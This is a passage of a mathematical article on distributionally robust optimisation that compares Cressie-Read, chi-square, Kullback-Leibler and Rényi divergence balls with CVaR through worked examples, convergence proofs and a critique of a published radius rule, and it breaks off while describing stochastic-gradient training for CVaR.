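In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) determined such worst-case distributions explicitly to measure how much a portfolio's expected loss depends on its assumed model. In *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) find the same inverse-derivative form in a related problem, which reweights candidate models instead of examples. The sign of the loss is reversed because that problem minimises the loss. They also show that penalising the divergence with coefficient λ has the same solution as limiting it to ρ, provided that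 the penalised solution has divergence exactly ρ and the loss is not constant. If the loss is constant, only the original distribution solves the penalised problem, while every distribution in the ball solves the constrained one.

### Powers of the excess loss

The Cressie-Read family uses

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

At k = 2 this is (t − 1)²/2, the chi-square divergence, and as k approaches 1 it becomes t log t − t + 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Take k > 1. The derivative is f_k′(t) = (t^(k−1) − 1)/(k − 1), and setting it equal to s gives t = (1 + (k − 1)s)^(1/(k−1)). If the bracket is negative, t = 0 is best. Substituting back,

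f_k\*(s) = ((1 + (k − 1)s)₊^k\* − 1)/k, with k\* = k/(k − 1).

Now insert this into the general dual and define a lower threshold η′ = η − λ/(k − 1). The dual becomes

η′ + ((k − 1)^k\*/k) · λ^(1−k\*) · E[(ℓ − η′)₊^k\*] + λ · (ρ + 1/(k(k − 1))).

The second term falls as λ grows and the third rises. Setting the derivative in λ to zero and writing η for η′ from now on, one obtains

worst-case loss = min over η of η + c_k(ρ) · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k\*])^(1/k\*), with c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

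This is Duchi and Namkoong's simplified dual. They note that Krokhmal had proposed the same expression as a higher-order generalisation of CVaR, without starting from a divergence.

A shorter argument explains the constant c_k(ρ). Because L has mean 1, E[f_k(L)] = (E[L^k] − 1)/(k(k − 1)). The ball therefore contains exactly the reweightings with (E[L^k])^(1/k) ≤ c_k(ρ). For any of them and any η,

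E[Lℓ] ≤ η + E[L(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + (E[L^k])^(1/k) · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k\*])^(1/k\*),

where the last step is Hölder's inequality. The proof for CVaR had the same structure, with the bound L ≤ 1/α in place of Hölder's inequality. So c_k(ρ) limits an average size of the weights where 1/α limits the largest one.

Losses below η don't affect the objective because their weight is zero. The slope of f_k at t = 0 is −1/(k − 1), which is finite, so removing the last of an example's weight adds only a limited amount of divergence per unit removed. If the example's loss is low enough, the worst-case weighting moves all of its weight to examples with higher losses. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the slope at 0 is minus infinity, so no example with a finite loss loses all its weight.

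Above the threshold η, the weights are proportional to (ℓ − η)₊^(1/(k−1)). The table compares two examples, one with a loss eight times as far above η as the other's.

| Divergence | k\* | Weight proportional to | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 3 | square of the excess | 64 |
| k = 2 (chi-square) | 2 | excess | 8 |
| k = 4 | 4/3 | cube root of the excess | 2 |
| Step function (CVaR) | 1 | constant | 1 |

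As k increases, large weights add more to the divergence, so the worst case spreads weight more evenly over the tail instead of concentrating it on the most extreme losses. Duchi and Namkoong also show that for any f that grows like t^k for large t, even outside the Cressie-Read family, the objective depends on the k\*-th moment of the tail in a similar way.

For CVaR, the optimal threshold η is a fixed quantile of the loss, and the share of losses above it is at most α. Under a power divergence, the optimal η depends on the sizes of the losses as well as their ranks, so the share above it can change when the worst loss grows.

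### Kullback-Leibler and entropic value at risk

For f(t) = t log t − t + 1, the conjugate is f\*(s) = e^s − 1, and the general dual reads

λE[exp((ℓ − η)/λ)] − λ + λρ + η.

The derivative in η is zero when the average of exp((ℓ − η)/λ) is 1, so η = λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]. Only one variable remains:

worst-case loss = inf over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). An extra λ of loss multiplies an example's weight by e, wherever on the scale it occurs.

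Kullback-Leibler balls have long been used outside machine learning. Duchi and Namkoong mention their use by Petersen and colleagues in control theory and by Hansen and Sargent in economics, where the decision maker assumes the worst about how a system will evolve. In finance, Ahmadi-Javid named the worst case over such a ball entropic value at risk. In *Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects*, Kallus and Oprescu (2023) study how a treatment changes tail measures of this kind. They pair the radius ρ = log(1/α) with tail fraction α and cite Ahmadi-Javid's result that entropic value at risk is then an upper bound on CVaR.

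The bound follows from the reweighting form. If no factor exceeds 1/α, then log L is at most log(1/α) wherever L is positive, and

E[L log L] ≤ log(1/α) · E[L] = log(1/α).

The ball therefore contains every reweighting that CVaR allows. It also contains others, some with factors far above 1/α, so the bound can be loose.

According to *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (2015), Ahmadi-Javid regarded entropic value at risk as computationally superior to other risk measures. One advantage is that when the loss ℓ is a sum of independent parts, the average of exp(ℓ/λ) is a product of separate averages, one for each part. With 20 parts of 10 possible values each, this requires 200 exponentials for a given λ, whereas computing CVaR by direct enumeration would require going through 10²⁰ combinations. There is no such saving on a training set, because it has one loss per example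 and CVaR then needs little more than a sort.

*Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same one-variable dual for the lowest expected reward, so the signs are again reversed. The paper adds a condition that keeps λ away from zero. In terms of losses, the probability of the largest loss must be below e^(−ρ). Otherwise the ball contains the distribution that puts all its weight on that loss, and the objective is just the maximum loss. With n equally likely examples and a unique worst one, this happens once ρ reaches log n, which is only 10.8 for n = 50,000. The chi-square ball first contains that distribution at ρ = (n − 1)/2, or about 25,000.

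### The weights on ten losses

For the ten losses of the running example, the flat reweighting that gives CVaR at α = 0.2 multiplies the weights of the two worst examples by 5. Its chi-square divergence is 2, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.2 × 5 × log 5 = log 5, about 1.61. With these values as the radii, each ball is just large enough to contain the flat reweighting, so neither worst case can be below 3.6.

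For chi-square, the constant is c₂(2) = √5 and the minimum is at η = 0.437. Four of the ten losses exceed this threshold. The average excess, counting the other six as zero, is 0.695, and each loss's weight is its excess divided by this average. For Kullback-Leibler, the best λ is about 1.06.

| Loss | Kullback-Leibler, ρ = log 5 | Chi-square, ρ = 2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 8.53 | 6.56 | 5 |
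| 2.2 | 0.60 | 2.54 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| each 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| each 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case mean loss | 4.44 | 3.91 | 3.60 |

Under Kullback-Leibler, every example keeps some weight, but one example gets 85% of the total. The second-worst example gets less weight than in ordinary training, even though its loss is more than twice the mean. Here, only losses above 2.74 gain weight. CVaR gives the losses 5.0 and 2.2 the same weight, and would still do so if the 5.0 were 50. Chi-square falls between the two.

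Equal radii do not make the divergences comparable. At ρ = log 5, chi-square would give 3.62 instead of 4.44.

### When the ball contains infinite losses

The divergences differ most when losses have a heavy tail. According to Duchi and Namkoong, the objective for a power k > 1 can be used if the k\*-th moment of the loss is finite. The Kullback-Leibler objective requires the average of exp(ℓ/λ) to be finite for some λ, which is a far stronger condition. If the average is infinite for every λ, so is the dual, however small the radius. *What's in a ball?* (2015) calls this a major drawback, since even a tiny ball then includes implausible models with infinite expected loss.

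For example, suppose the loss under P exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance 0.75. Let Q be a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to P and weight ε to P restricted to losses above t. By convexity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is at most ε log(t³), or 3ε log t. The added weight on large losses contributes at least εt to the expected loss, while the reduced weight on P subtracts only 1.5ε. Setting ε = ρ/(3 log t) therefore keeps Q within a fixed radius ρ and raises the expected loss by about ρt/(3 log t), which grows without limit as t increases.

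At ρ = 0.01 and t = 1,000,000, the permitted share ε is about 0.00024, and the expected loss under Q is at least 241, even though a loss above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸ under P. For the same radius, the worst-case expected loss under a chi-square limit is at most 1.63. The limits differ because moving a given share of probability onto a rare event increases the chi-square divergence in proportion to the factor by which the event's probability is multiplied, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

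Reweighting a finite dataset cannot raise the expected loss above the largest observed loss, so the Kullback-Leibler objective is always finite. With losses like these, though, it keeps rising as the dataset grows, without converging.

*Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* addresses another problem, that a worst-case distribution may not exist even when the optimal value is finite. Reweightings may approach that value only by moving less and less probability to larger and larger losses. The paper therefore studies where near-optimal distributions are located. CVaR has neither problem when the mean loss is finite. It is at most 1/α times the mean of a non-negative loss, and the flat weights attain the optimal value.

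### Small balls

When ρ is small, the differences among smooth divergences almost disappear. Let μ be the mean loss and σ its standard deviation. For chi-square, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E[Lℓ] − μ = E[(L − 1)(ℓ − μ)] ≤ √(E[(L − 1)²]) · σ ≤ √(2ρ) · σ.

The reweighting L = 1 + √(2ρ)(ℓ − μ)/σ attains the bound, provided that it makes no weight negative. So up to some radius the chi-square objective equals

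μ + √(2ρσ²),

the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the ten losses σ² is 2.136, and the equality holds up to ρ = 1.32. At ρ = 0.125 the worst case is 1.73, a little above the 1.65 that the mild reweighting by 2 and 0.75 achieved with the same divergence. At ρ = 2 the formula gives 3.92, still very close to the correct value of 3.91.

Beyond the point where the lowest weight reaches zero, the two objectives can differ a great deal. The example that showed the mean plus twice the standard deviation to be incoherent had two equally likely losses, 10 and 0. For those losses, the mean plus twice the standard deviation is 15, while the chi-square objective at ρ = 2 is 10.

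Any other smooth f is close to f″(1)(t − 1)²/2 near t = 1, so in a small ball it acts like a rescaled chi-square divergence. All members of the Cressie-Read family have f″(1) = 1, so they give the same first-order expansion of the worst-case mean loss. For the ten losses at ρ = 0.01, this expansion gives 1.207. Chi-square gives exactly the same value, and Kullback-Leibler gives 1.216. The choice of k therefore matters mainly for large shifts.

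A small radius is natural when the concern is sampling error. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that f-divergence sets arise as confidence sets when probabilities are estimated from data. Duchi and Namkoong consider a radius proportional to 1/n appropriate for good average performance under P, and a fixed radius appropriate for protection against distribution shift, where P itself may change. With radius ρ/n, the extra term is √(2ρ/n) · σ, which has the form of a confidence margin for a mean. For 10,000 examples with the standard deviation of the running example, the usual one-sided 95% margin corresponds to ρ = 1.35 and adds only 0.024 to the loss, so the objective barely differs from that of ERM.

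Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the first-order term as a measure of robustness. Their "worst-case sensitivity" is the rate at which the worst expected loss rises as the uncertainty set starts to grow from P alone. It differs sharply between smooth divergences and hard limits on the weights:

| Uncertainty set | Initial increase in the objective |
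|---|---|
| Smooth f | √(2ρσ²/f″(1)) |
| Total variation, f(t) = \|t − 1\| | (ρ/2) · (largest loss − smallest loss) |
| Weights between 0 and 1/α, α near 1 (CVaR) | (1 − α) · (mean loss − smallest loss) |
| Mixture of P, with share 1 − ε, and the CVaR set at a fixed α | ε · (CVaR_α − mean loss) |

The CVaR row depends on the gap between the mean and the *smallest* loss, which is surprising for a tail measure. If α is slightly below 1, nearly every example can have the maximum weight, so the only way to raise the expected loss is to take weight from the easiest examples and spread it equally over the rest. For the ten losses at α = 0.9, the expansion gives 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.09, and the exact value is 1.10. Changing the two worst losses from 2.2 and 5.0 to 3.5 and 3.7 would keep their sum the same, so CVaR at 0.9 would not change, but the chi-square objective would fall with the variance. Minimising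 CVaR with α close to 1 therefore disregards the easiest examples rather than emphasising the hardest.

The last row of the table shows a mild objective that does focus on the hard cases. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the two worst examples each have weight 1.4 and the others have weight 0.9. The objective is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.26. This is also an f-divergence problem, with an f that is zero between 1 − ε and 1 − ε + ε/α and infinite elsewhere.

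Gotoh and colleagues argue from these differences that one should choose the uncertainty set by the kind of spread one wants to reduce. A solution that is robust under one set can be less robust than the ordinary solution under another.

### Every divergence ball as a mixture of CVaRs

Kusuoka's theorem expresses the objective over any f-divergence ball as

max over m in M of the average of CVaR_α when α is drawn from m,

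where m is a distribution over tail fractions and the set M of permitted distributions depends on f and ρ. (In general the maximum may be a supremum.) The theorem requires an objective that depends only on the distribution of the losses, a property known as law invariance. Shapiro shows that an objective has this property whenever its uncertainty set does, meaning that the set contains every reweighting whose factors have the same distribution as those of a permitted one. An f-divergence ball qualifies, because E[f(L)] does not depend on which example has which factor.

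With ten equally likely examples, exchanging two factors leaves the divergence unchanged, so in the worst case the factors fall from the hardest example to the easiest. Any such sequence is a weighted average of flat layers. The layer at tail fraction j/10 puts a weight of 10/j on each of the worst j examples and zero on the rest, as CVaR does.

Under chi-square, the four hardest of the ten examples have weights of 6.56, 2.54, 0.67 and 0.23. All four have a weight of at least 0.23, and this shared weight forms a layer at α = 0.4. The layer's share of the total weight is 0.4 × 0.23, or 9.4% using the unrounded weight. The next layer covers the three hardest examples and has a height of 0.67 − 0.23, and the higher layers follow the same pattern. The table gives the shares for both the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler weights.

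| Tail fraction α | CVaR_α | Share under Kullback-Leibler | Share under chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| 0.2 | 3.60 | 8.5% | 37.4% |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 1.3% | 12.9% |
| 0.4 | 2.18 | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.82 to 1.23 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 1.0 (mean loss) | 1.00 | 8.3% | 0 |

Averaging the CVaR values weighted by the chi-square shares gives 3.91 again, and weighting them by the Kullback-Leibler shares gives 4.44. Here the Kullback-Leibler objective is mostly the maximum loss, plus a small contribution from the average loss used in ordinary training.

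These shares are specific to the ten losses. Each example has a rank u, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest. For a distribution m over tail fractions α, the example's weight is the average of 1/α over all draws from m, with draws where α < u counted as zero. The set M contains every m whose weights have an f-divergence of at most ρ. When training changes the losses, a different m in M can become the worst case.

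For this reason, the subpopulation size that corresponds to a given radius depends on the losses. Three sets of ten losses, each with mean 1, illustrate this for the chi-square ball with ρ = 2. If one loss is 10 and the rest are 0, the worst case is 7, which equals CVaR at α = 1/7, or about 0.14. In the running example, the worst case is 3.91, which equals CVaR at α = 0.16. If two losses are 5 and the rest are 0, the worst case is 5, which CVaR reaches at α = 0.2.

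## In what sense is CVaR the limit of f-divergence problems?

Raising the order k of a Cressie-Read divergence evens out the worst-case weights in the tail, but the limit of the objective depends on how the radius ρ changes with k. If ρ stays fixed, the objective tends to the ordinary mean loss, and DRO reduces to ERM. To get CVaR with α below 1, ρ must grow exponentially in k, at a rate set by α. The limit is easier to state with the Rényi divergence, a logarithmic transform of the Cressie-Read divergence, because a fixed Rényi radius corresponds to a Cressie-Read radius that grows at this rate.

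### Two families of shrinking sets

As before, a Cressie-Read ball of radius ρ is the set of reweightings with

(E[L^k])^(1/k) ≤ c_k(ρ), where c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

The left-hand side is the power mean of order k of the weights. By Jensen's inequality, power means never decrease as the order rises, and they tend to the largest weight. For example, the reweighting that gives CVaR at α = 0.2 puts weight 5 on a fifth of the cases and 0 on the rest. Its power mean is 2.24 at k = 2, 4.26 at k = 10 and 4.84 at k = 50.

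If the bound on the power mean is fixed at c = 1/α, increasing k can remove reweightings from the set but never add any. A reweighting with L ≤ 1/α always stays, because a power mean cannot exceed the largest weight. Any other reweighting has L ≥ 1/α + δ, for some δ > 0, on a set of cases with probability m > 0. Its power mean is at least (1/α + δ) · m^(1/k), which tends to 1/α + δ as k increases, so the reweighting eventually drops out. The intersection of these sets is therefore {L : L ≤ 1/α}, the uncertainty set of CVaR.

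The Rényi divergence of order k is

log E[L^k]/(k − 1).

A Rényi ball of radius log(1/α) therefore requires E[L^k] ≤ α^(−(k−1)), which limits the power mean to α^(−(k−1)/k). This limit rises with k towards 1/α, so it is not obvious that the balls shrink. They do, because E_P[L^k] = E_Q[L^(k−1)]: one factor of L turns an average under P into an average under Q. The exponential of the Rényi divergence is thus

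(E_Q[L^(k−1)])^(1/(k−1)),

a power mean of order k − 1 under Q, and it too never decreases in k and tends to the largest weight. At k = 1 the order of the power mean is zero, which stands for the geometric mean, and its logarithm is E_Q[log L], the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) states that Rényi divergence is nondecreasing in its order, for all orders from 0 to infinity. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (Pichler and Schlotter, 2018) proves this by showing that the derivative with respect to the order k is a Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by (k − 1)², which cannot be negative. It also points out that a flat reweighting, with 1/α on a share α of the cases and 0 elsewhere, has the same Rényi divergence, log(1/α), at every order.

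No reweighting in the CVaR set has a larger divergence than the flat one. If L ≤ 1/α, then L^k ≤ α^(−(k−1)) · L, and taking the mean gives

E[L^k] ≤ α^(−(k−1)).

So the Rényi ball of radius log(1/α) contains the CVaR set at every order. If some event has probability exactly α, no ball of smaller radius contains the CVaR set.

### Why the objectives converge

A proof that the worst-case losses converge has to work with those losses directly, and not only with the fact that the sets shrink. The worst case over each set can stay well above the worst case over their intersection, and it does when the losses are very heavy-tailed.

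Let R_k be the largest expected loss over the reweightings with power mean at most c_k. Suppose c_k tends to 1/α and is never below α^(−(k−1)/k). The constant bound 1/α and the Rényi bound satisfy both conditions.

The lower bound is immediate. Each set contains the CVaR set, so R_k ≥ CVaR_α for every k.

For the upper bound, the dual of the Cressie-Read problem gives, for any threshold η,

R_k ≤ η + c_k · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k\*])^(1/k\*), with k\* = k/(k − 1).

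The best threshold changes with k, but the inequality holds for every threshold, so one can use η = VaR_α throughout. As k goes to infinity, k\* goes to 1 and c_k to 1/α, and the right-hand side tends to

VaR_α + E[(ℓ − VaR_α)₊]/α = CVaR_α.

R_k lies between CVaR_α and a quantity that tends to CVaR_α, so it converges to CVaR_α as well.

The lower condition on c_k shortens the proof but isn't essential. Suppose c_k violates it but still approaches 1/α from below. For any tail fraction α′ slightly larger than α, c_k eventually exceeds 1/α′, and from then on R_k ≥ CVaR_α′. CVaR is continuous in its tail fraction, so letting α′ fall to α gives the same limit. At α = 1 the lower bound is the mean loss, which every set allows. The limit is therefore CVaR_α whenever c_k tends to 1/α.

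The upper bound requires the loss to have a finite mean and the excess (ℓ − VaR_α)₊ to have a finite p-th moment for some p > 1. The excess then has a finite k\*-th moment for large k, and this moment converges to the mean of the excess. Without the moment condition, convergence can fail. Suppose the probability that ℓ exceeds t is proportional to 1/(t · (log t)²) for large t. The mean and CVaR are finite, but every moment of order above 1 is infinite, so R_k is infinite for every finite k and does not converge to CVaR. A finite training set always satisfies both conditions.

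If the loss is bounded, the same argument shows how fast R_k converges. Let T = CVaR_α − VaR_α be the average excess over the threshold within the tail, and let M be the largest possible excess. Since (ℓ − VaR_α)₊^k\* is at most M^(k\*−1) · (ℓ − VaR_α)₊, the upper bound for the Rényi ball of radius log(1/α) simplifies to

CVaR_α ≤ R_k ≤ VaR_α + T · (M/T)^(1/k).

If every case in the tail has the same loss, M equals T and R_k equals CVaR for every k. If the largest excess is 100 times the average excess, the bound guarantees that R_k is within 0.05T of CVaR only when k is at least about 95. At k = 2, which is the chi-square objective, the bound allows R_k to be as much as 10T above VaR. The chi-square objective is therefore not a reliable approximation to CVaR when the tail is long.

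### How fast the radius has to grow

In terms of the Cressie-Read radius, the two families correspond to

constant limit 1/α: ρ_k = (α^(−k) − 1)/(k(k − 1))  
Rényi radius log(1/α): ρ_k = (α^(−(k−1)) − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

Both grow like α^(−k)/(k(k − 1)), up to a constant factor. The constant doesn't affect the limit, because its k-th root tends to 1. For α < 1, the exact requirement is that (log ρ_k)/k tends to log(1/α).

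If ρ is fixed instead, 1 + k(k − 1)ρ grows only like k², so its k-th root tends to 1. The limit is then CVaR with 1/α = 1, which is the mean loss.

To see the difference in numbers, take a loss that is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.05, and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The worst-case expected loss is the largest probability q that a permitted Q can give to the bad outcome. For such a Q,

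E[L^k] = 0.05 · (q/0.05)^k + 0.95 · ((1 − q)/0.95)^k,

and q rises until this reaches the limit or q reaches 1. At k = 1 the Rényi and fixed-ρ columns use the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| Order k | Power mean at most 5 | Rényi radius log 5 | Cressie-Read ρ equivalent to Rényi radius log 5 | Fixed Cressie-Read ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.49 |
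| 4 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 10.3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 21,701 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 7.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.06 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.05 |

The fourth column lists radii and the others list worst-case losses. The worst-case losses for both families with a growing radius approach 0.25. The values in the Rényi column for k = 10 and k = 50 agree with the upper bound, which is 0.25 · 4^(1/k) for this loss. With ρ fixed at 2, the worst case is already below CVaR at k = 4 and is close to the mean at k = 50.

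The shape of f_k explains the fixed-ρ limit. The second derivative of f_k is t^(k−2), and f_k and its slope are both zero at t = 1, so a larger k raises f_k(t) for every t above 1 and lowers it for every t between 0 and 1. In the limit, f_k is infinite above 1 and zero from 0 to 1, which is a step function like the one for CVaR but with the step at 1 instead of 1/α. No weight can then exceed 1, and since the weights average 1, they must all equal 1.

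Dividing f_k by f_k(1/α) moves the step to 1/α. For α < 1, the ratio f_k(t)/f_k(1/α) tends to 0 for t below 1/α and to infinity for t above it. A ball of radius 1 for the rescaled function is the same set as a ball of radius f_k(1/α) for f_k, which connects the growing radii to the step function that represents CVaR.

### Balls of equal radius are not nested

Duchi and Namkoong write that, as k grows, the Cressie-Read ball shrinks and its objective becomes smaller. *On the Distributional Robustness of Finite Rational Inattention Models* (Melo, 2022) repeats the statement for a model of decision makers who distrust their prior beliefs and for whom acquiring information takes effort. Both works keep ρ fixed. The statement is right about the limit, where the objective falls to the mean, and it describes the last column of the table, but it does not hold for every increase in k.

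A reweighting that gives weight 0 to a fifth of the cases and 1.25 to the rest has divergence 0.125 at k = 2 but only 0.094 at k = 3. With ρ = 0.1, it is therefore in the k = 3 ball but not the k = 2 ball. Most of the divergence comes from the cases with weight 0, and f_k(0) = 1/k, so removing a case adds less divergence as k increases.

The objective can rise as a result. Suppose the loss is 0 on that fifth of the cases and 1 on the rest, so its mean is 0.8. At ρ = 0.1, the worst-case mean loss is 0.979 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3.

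By contrast, the divergence of a reweighting that concentrates on rare cases rises with k. If 0.2% of cases have weight 10 and the rest are weighted equally, the divergence is 0.081 at k = 2 and 0.324 at k = 3. So at ρ = 0.1 neither ball contains the other. Raising k at a fixed ρ makes it harder to emphasise a few extreme cases and easier to ignore a few easy ones. The claim that the ball shrinks fits shifts towards rare, hard cases, which DRO is usually meant to address.

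Duchi and Namkoong also describe CVaR as their objective at k = ∞, or k\* = 1. This is correct if the constant multiplying the expected excess is 1/α. Letting k → ∞ in c_k(ρ) with ρ fixed does not give that constant, because c_k(ρ) tends to 1. Their CVaR example avoids the ambiguity by using the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest weight, with radius log(1/α).

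### The order of the objectives at matched radii

Because the Rényi balls of radius log(1/α) shrink as k grows, their objectives have a fixed order for every loss:

mean ≤ CVaR_α ≤ chi-square ≤ Kullback-Leibler ≤ largest loss.

The chi-square radius here is ρ = (1/α − 1)/2, and the Kullback-Leibler radius is ρ = log(1/α). This chain includes the result that entropic value at risk bounds CVaR from above. For the ten losses of the running example at α = 0.2, the objective falls from 4.44 for Kullback-Leibler to 3.91 for chi-square, 3.72 at k = 4, 3.64 at k = 10 and 3.61 at k = 50, compared with a CVaR of 3.60.

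Pichler and Schlotter extend the family to orders below k = 1. For orders between 0 and 1, with any positive radius, the worst-case loss is finite only if the loss is bounded, because a reweighting can move a small but fixed share of probability onto ever rarer events. For negative orders, the divergence of a positive L is at most 0, so the divergence constraint has no effect and the objective becomes the largest possible loss.

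Matching radii also gives a partial answer to a question that Duchi and Namkoong consider hard, namely which subpopulation sizes a divergence ball protects. Solving the Rényi formula for α gives

α_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k−1)).

A Cressie-Read ball of radius ρ contains the CVaR set for tail fraction α_k(ρ), so its objective is an upper bound on the mean loss of every subpopulation with a share of at least α_k(ρ). For chi-square, α₂(ρ) = 1/(1 + 2ρ), and for Kullback-Leibler it is e^(−ρ). At ρ = 2 the chi-square ball covers all subpopulations down to a share of 0.2. The three sets of ten losses examined earlier had equivalent CVaR tail fractions of about 0.14, 0.16 and 0.2, none above this value. The formula gives an upper bound on the equivalent tail fraction, and the gap between the two depends on the losses.

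The conversion helps interpret experiments that compare different values of k. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers with ρ = 0.5 and k equal to 1.5, 2 and 4. The matched tail fractions are 0.53, 0.50 and 0.52, so the three balls guarantee protection for subpopulations of almost the same size, and the comparison mostly reflects how each divergence treats extreme weights. A second simulation, on regression, used the same values of k with ρ up to 4.5. At ρ = 4.5, the matched tail fractions are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.26, so a difference between k = 1.5 and k = 4 could come from the size of the protected subpopulations as much as from the order of the divergence.

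### Higher-moment risk measures

Krokhmal's generalisation of CVaR has the same formula as the Cressie-Read dual, but its constant is a free parameter with no radius behind it:

inf over η of η + c · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^p])^(1/p).

*A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) studies this measure for finite p > 1 and c > 1. Here p corresponds to k\*, and the uncertainty set contains the reweightings whose power mean of order k = p/(p − 1) is at most c. The set would contain only L = 1 at c = 1 and would be empty for c < 1, because the power mean of weights that average 1 is at least 1.

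With c fixed at 1/α, the measure tends to CVaR_α as p falls to 1, under the same moment condition as before. As p goes to infinity, k goes to 1, and every reweighting satisfies the bound on the power mean of order 1. For α < 1 and a bounded loss, the measure therefore tends to the largest possible loss. In the table above, for example, the worst case in the column with a power mean of at most 5 is already 1 at k = 2, because putting all the probability on the bad outcome gives a power mean of √20, or about 4.47.

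The Rényi version lets the constant change with p. Zou (2026), in *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk*, gives the formula, which in terms of tail fractions is

min over η of η + (1/α)^(1/p) · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^p])^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. As p grows, the constant falls towards 1, so the measure approaches entropic value at risk rather than the largest loss. Pichler and Schlotter present the family as an interpolation between CVaR and entropic value at risk. Its single parameter α has a fixed meaning, whereas a fixed constant c gives a far more conservative measure at high p than at low p.

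Zou argues for using p > 1 because CVaR depends only on the average of the tail, not on its shape. If the two worst of the ten losses were both 3.6 instead of 2.2 and 5.0, CVaR at α = 0.2 would not change, but the measure with p = 2, which is the chi-square objective at ρ = 2, would fall from 3.91 to 3.60. Zou also considers a tail fraction that can vary with the size of the loss, and shows that the measure is then convex only if the fraction is constant.

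### Choosing the radius from the smallest group

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, a paper on robust training with outliers in the data, choose the radius by another rule. If α is the share of the smallest group that the model should serve well, they set

ρ = f_k(1/α).

For k = 2 the radius is (1/α − 1)²/2. They claim that the loss of the worst group is at most CVaR_α, and that CVaR_α is at most the chi-square objective with this radius. The radius grows at the right rate for the objective to tend to CVaR as k increases. But at k = 2, the second inequality holds for every loss only if α is at most 1/2.

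The proof by Zhai and colleagues has a gap. A reweighting L in the CVaR set has no weight above 1/α, and f_k(t) increases for t above 1. They conclude that f_k(L) is at most f_k(1/α) for every case, and hence on average. But f_k(t) also increases as t falls from 1 to 0, reaching 1/k at t = 0. For chi-square, f₂(0) is 1/2, which is larger than f₂(1/α) when α > 1/2.

Suppose a group makes up 80% of the population and has a loss of 1 on every case, while everyone else has a loss of 0. With α = 0.8, the rule gives ρ = 0.03125. The group's average loss and the CVaR at 0.8 are both 1, but the chi-square objective is 0.9, so it is not an upper bound on either.

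Comparing f_k(1/α) with the smallest radius that contains the CVaR set gives the general condition

α ≤ k^(−1/(k−1)).

The largest permitted α is 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.77 at k = 10, and it tends to 1/e, or about 0.37, as k falls to 1. The restriction rarely matters for chi-square (k = 2), because the smaller of two non-overlapping groups makes up at most half the population. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, Zhai and colleagues use groups such as "male" and "female" that split the population in two, so the smallest group is within the valid range.

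For small α, by contrast, the rule gives too large a radius. Its proof gives every case the maximum weight 1/α, although at most a share α of the cases can have it. The resulting chi-square radius is 1/α − 1 times the radius needed to contain the CVaR set. At α = 0.2 it is 8 instead of 2, and at α = 0.05 it is 180.5 instead of 9.5. For the loss that is 1 with probability 0.05, at α = 0.2, the radius of 8 gives a worst case of 0.92, while the matched radius gives 0.49 and CVaR is 0.25. A chi-square ball of radius 8 covers all subpopulations down to a share of 1/17, or about 6%, rather than 20%. An experiment that uses this rule to compare CVaR with chi-square DRO at the same small α therefore trains the chi-square model against a much larger set of shifts.

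## How is a model trained on CVaR in practice?

Most large models are trained with stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a small random set of examples, called a mini-batch, and computes the gradient of their average loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. This works for ERM because the gradient on a random batch equals the full gradient on average. CVaR is harder because only tail examples contribute to the gradient, and the batch alone is not enough to tell which examples those are. The training algorithm can either carry an estimate of the threshold η from step to step or compute a new threshold from each batch.

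### The joint method

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula turns CVaR into an average over examples with η as an extra variable, so one can run gradient descent on θ and η together:

1. Choose starting values for θ and η, and step sizes γ for θ and δ for η.
2. Draw a random example and compute its loss ℓ and gradient ∇ℓ.
3. If ℓ > η, replace θ with θ − (γ/α)∇ℓ and raise η by δ(1/α − 1).
4. If ℓ ≤ η, leave θ as it is and lower η by δ.
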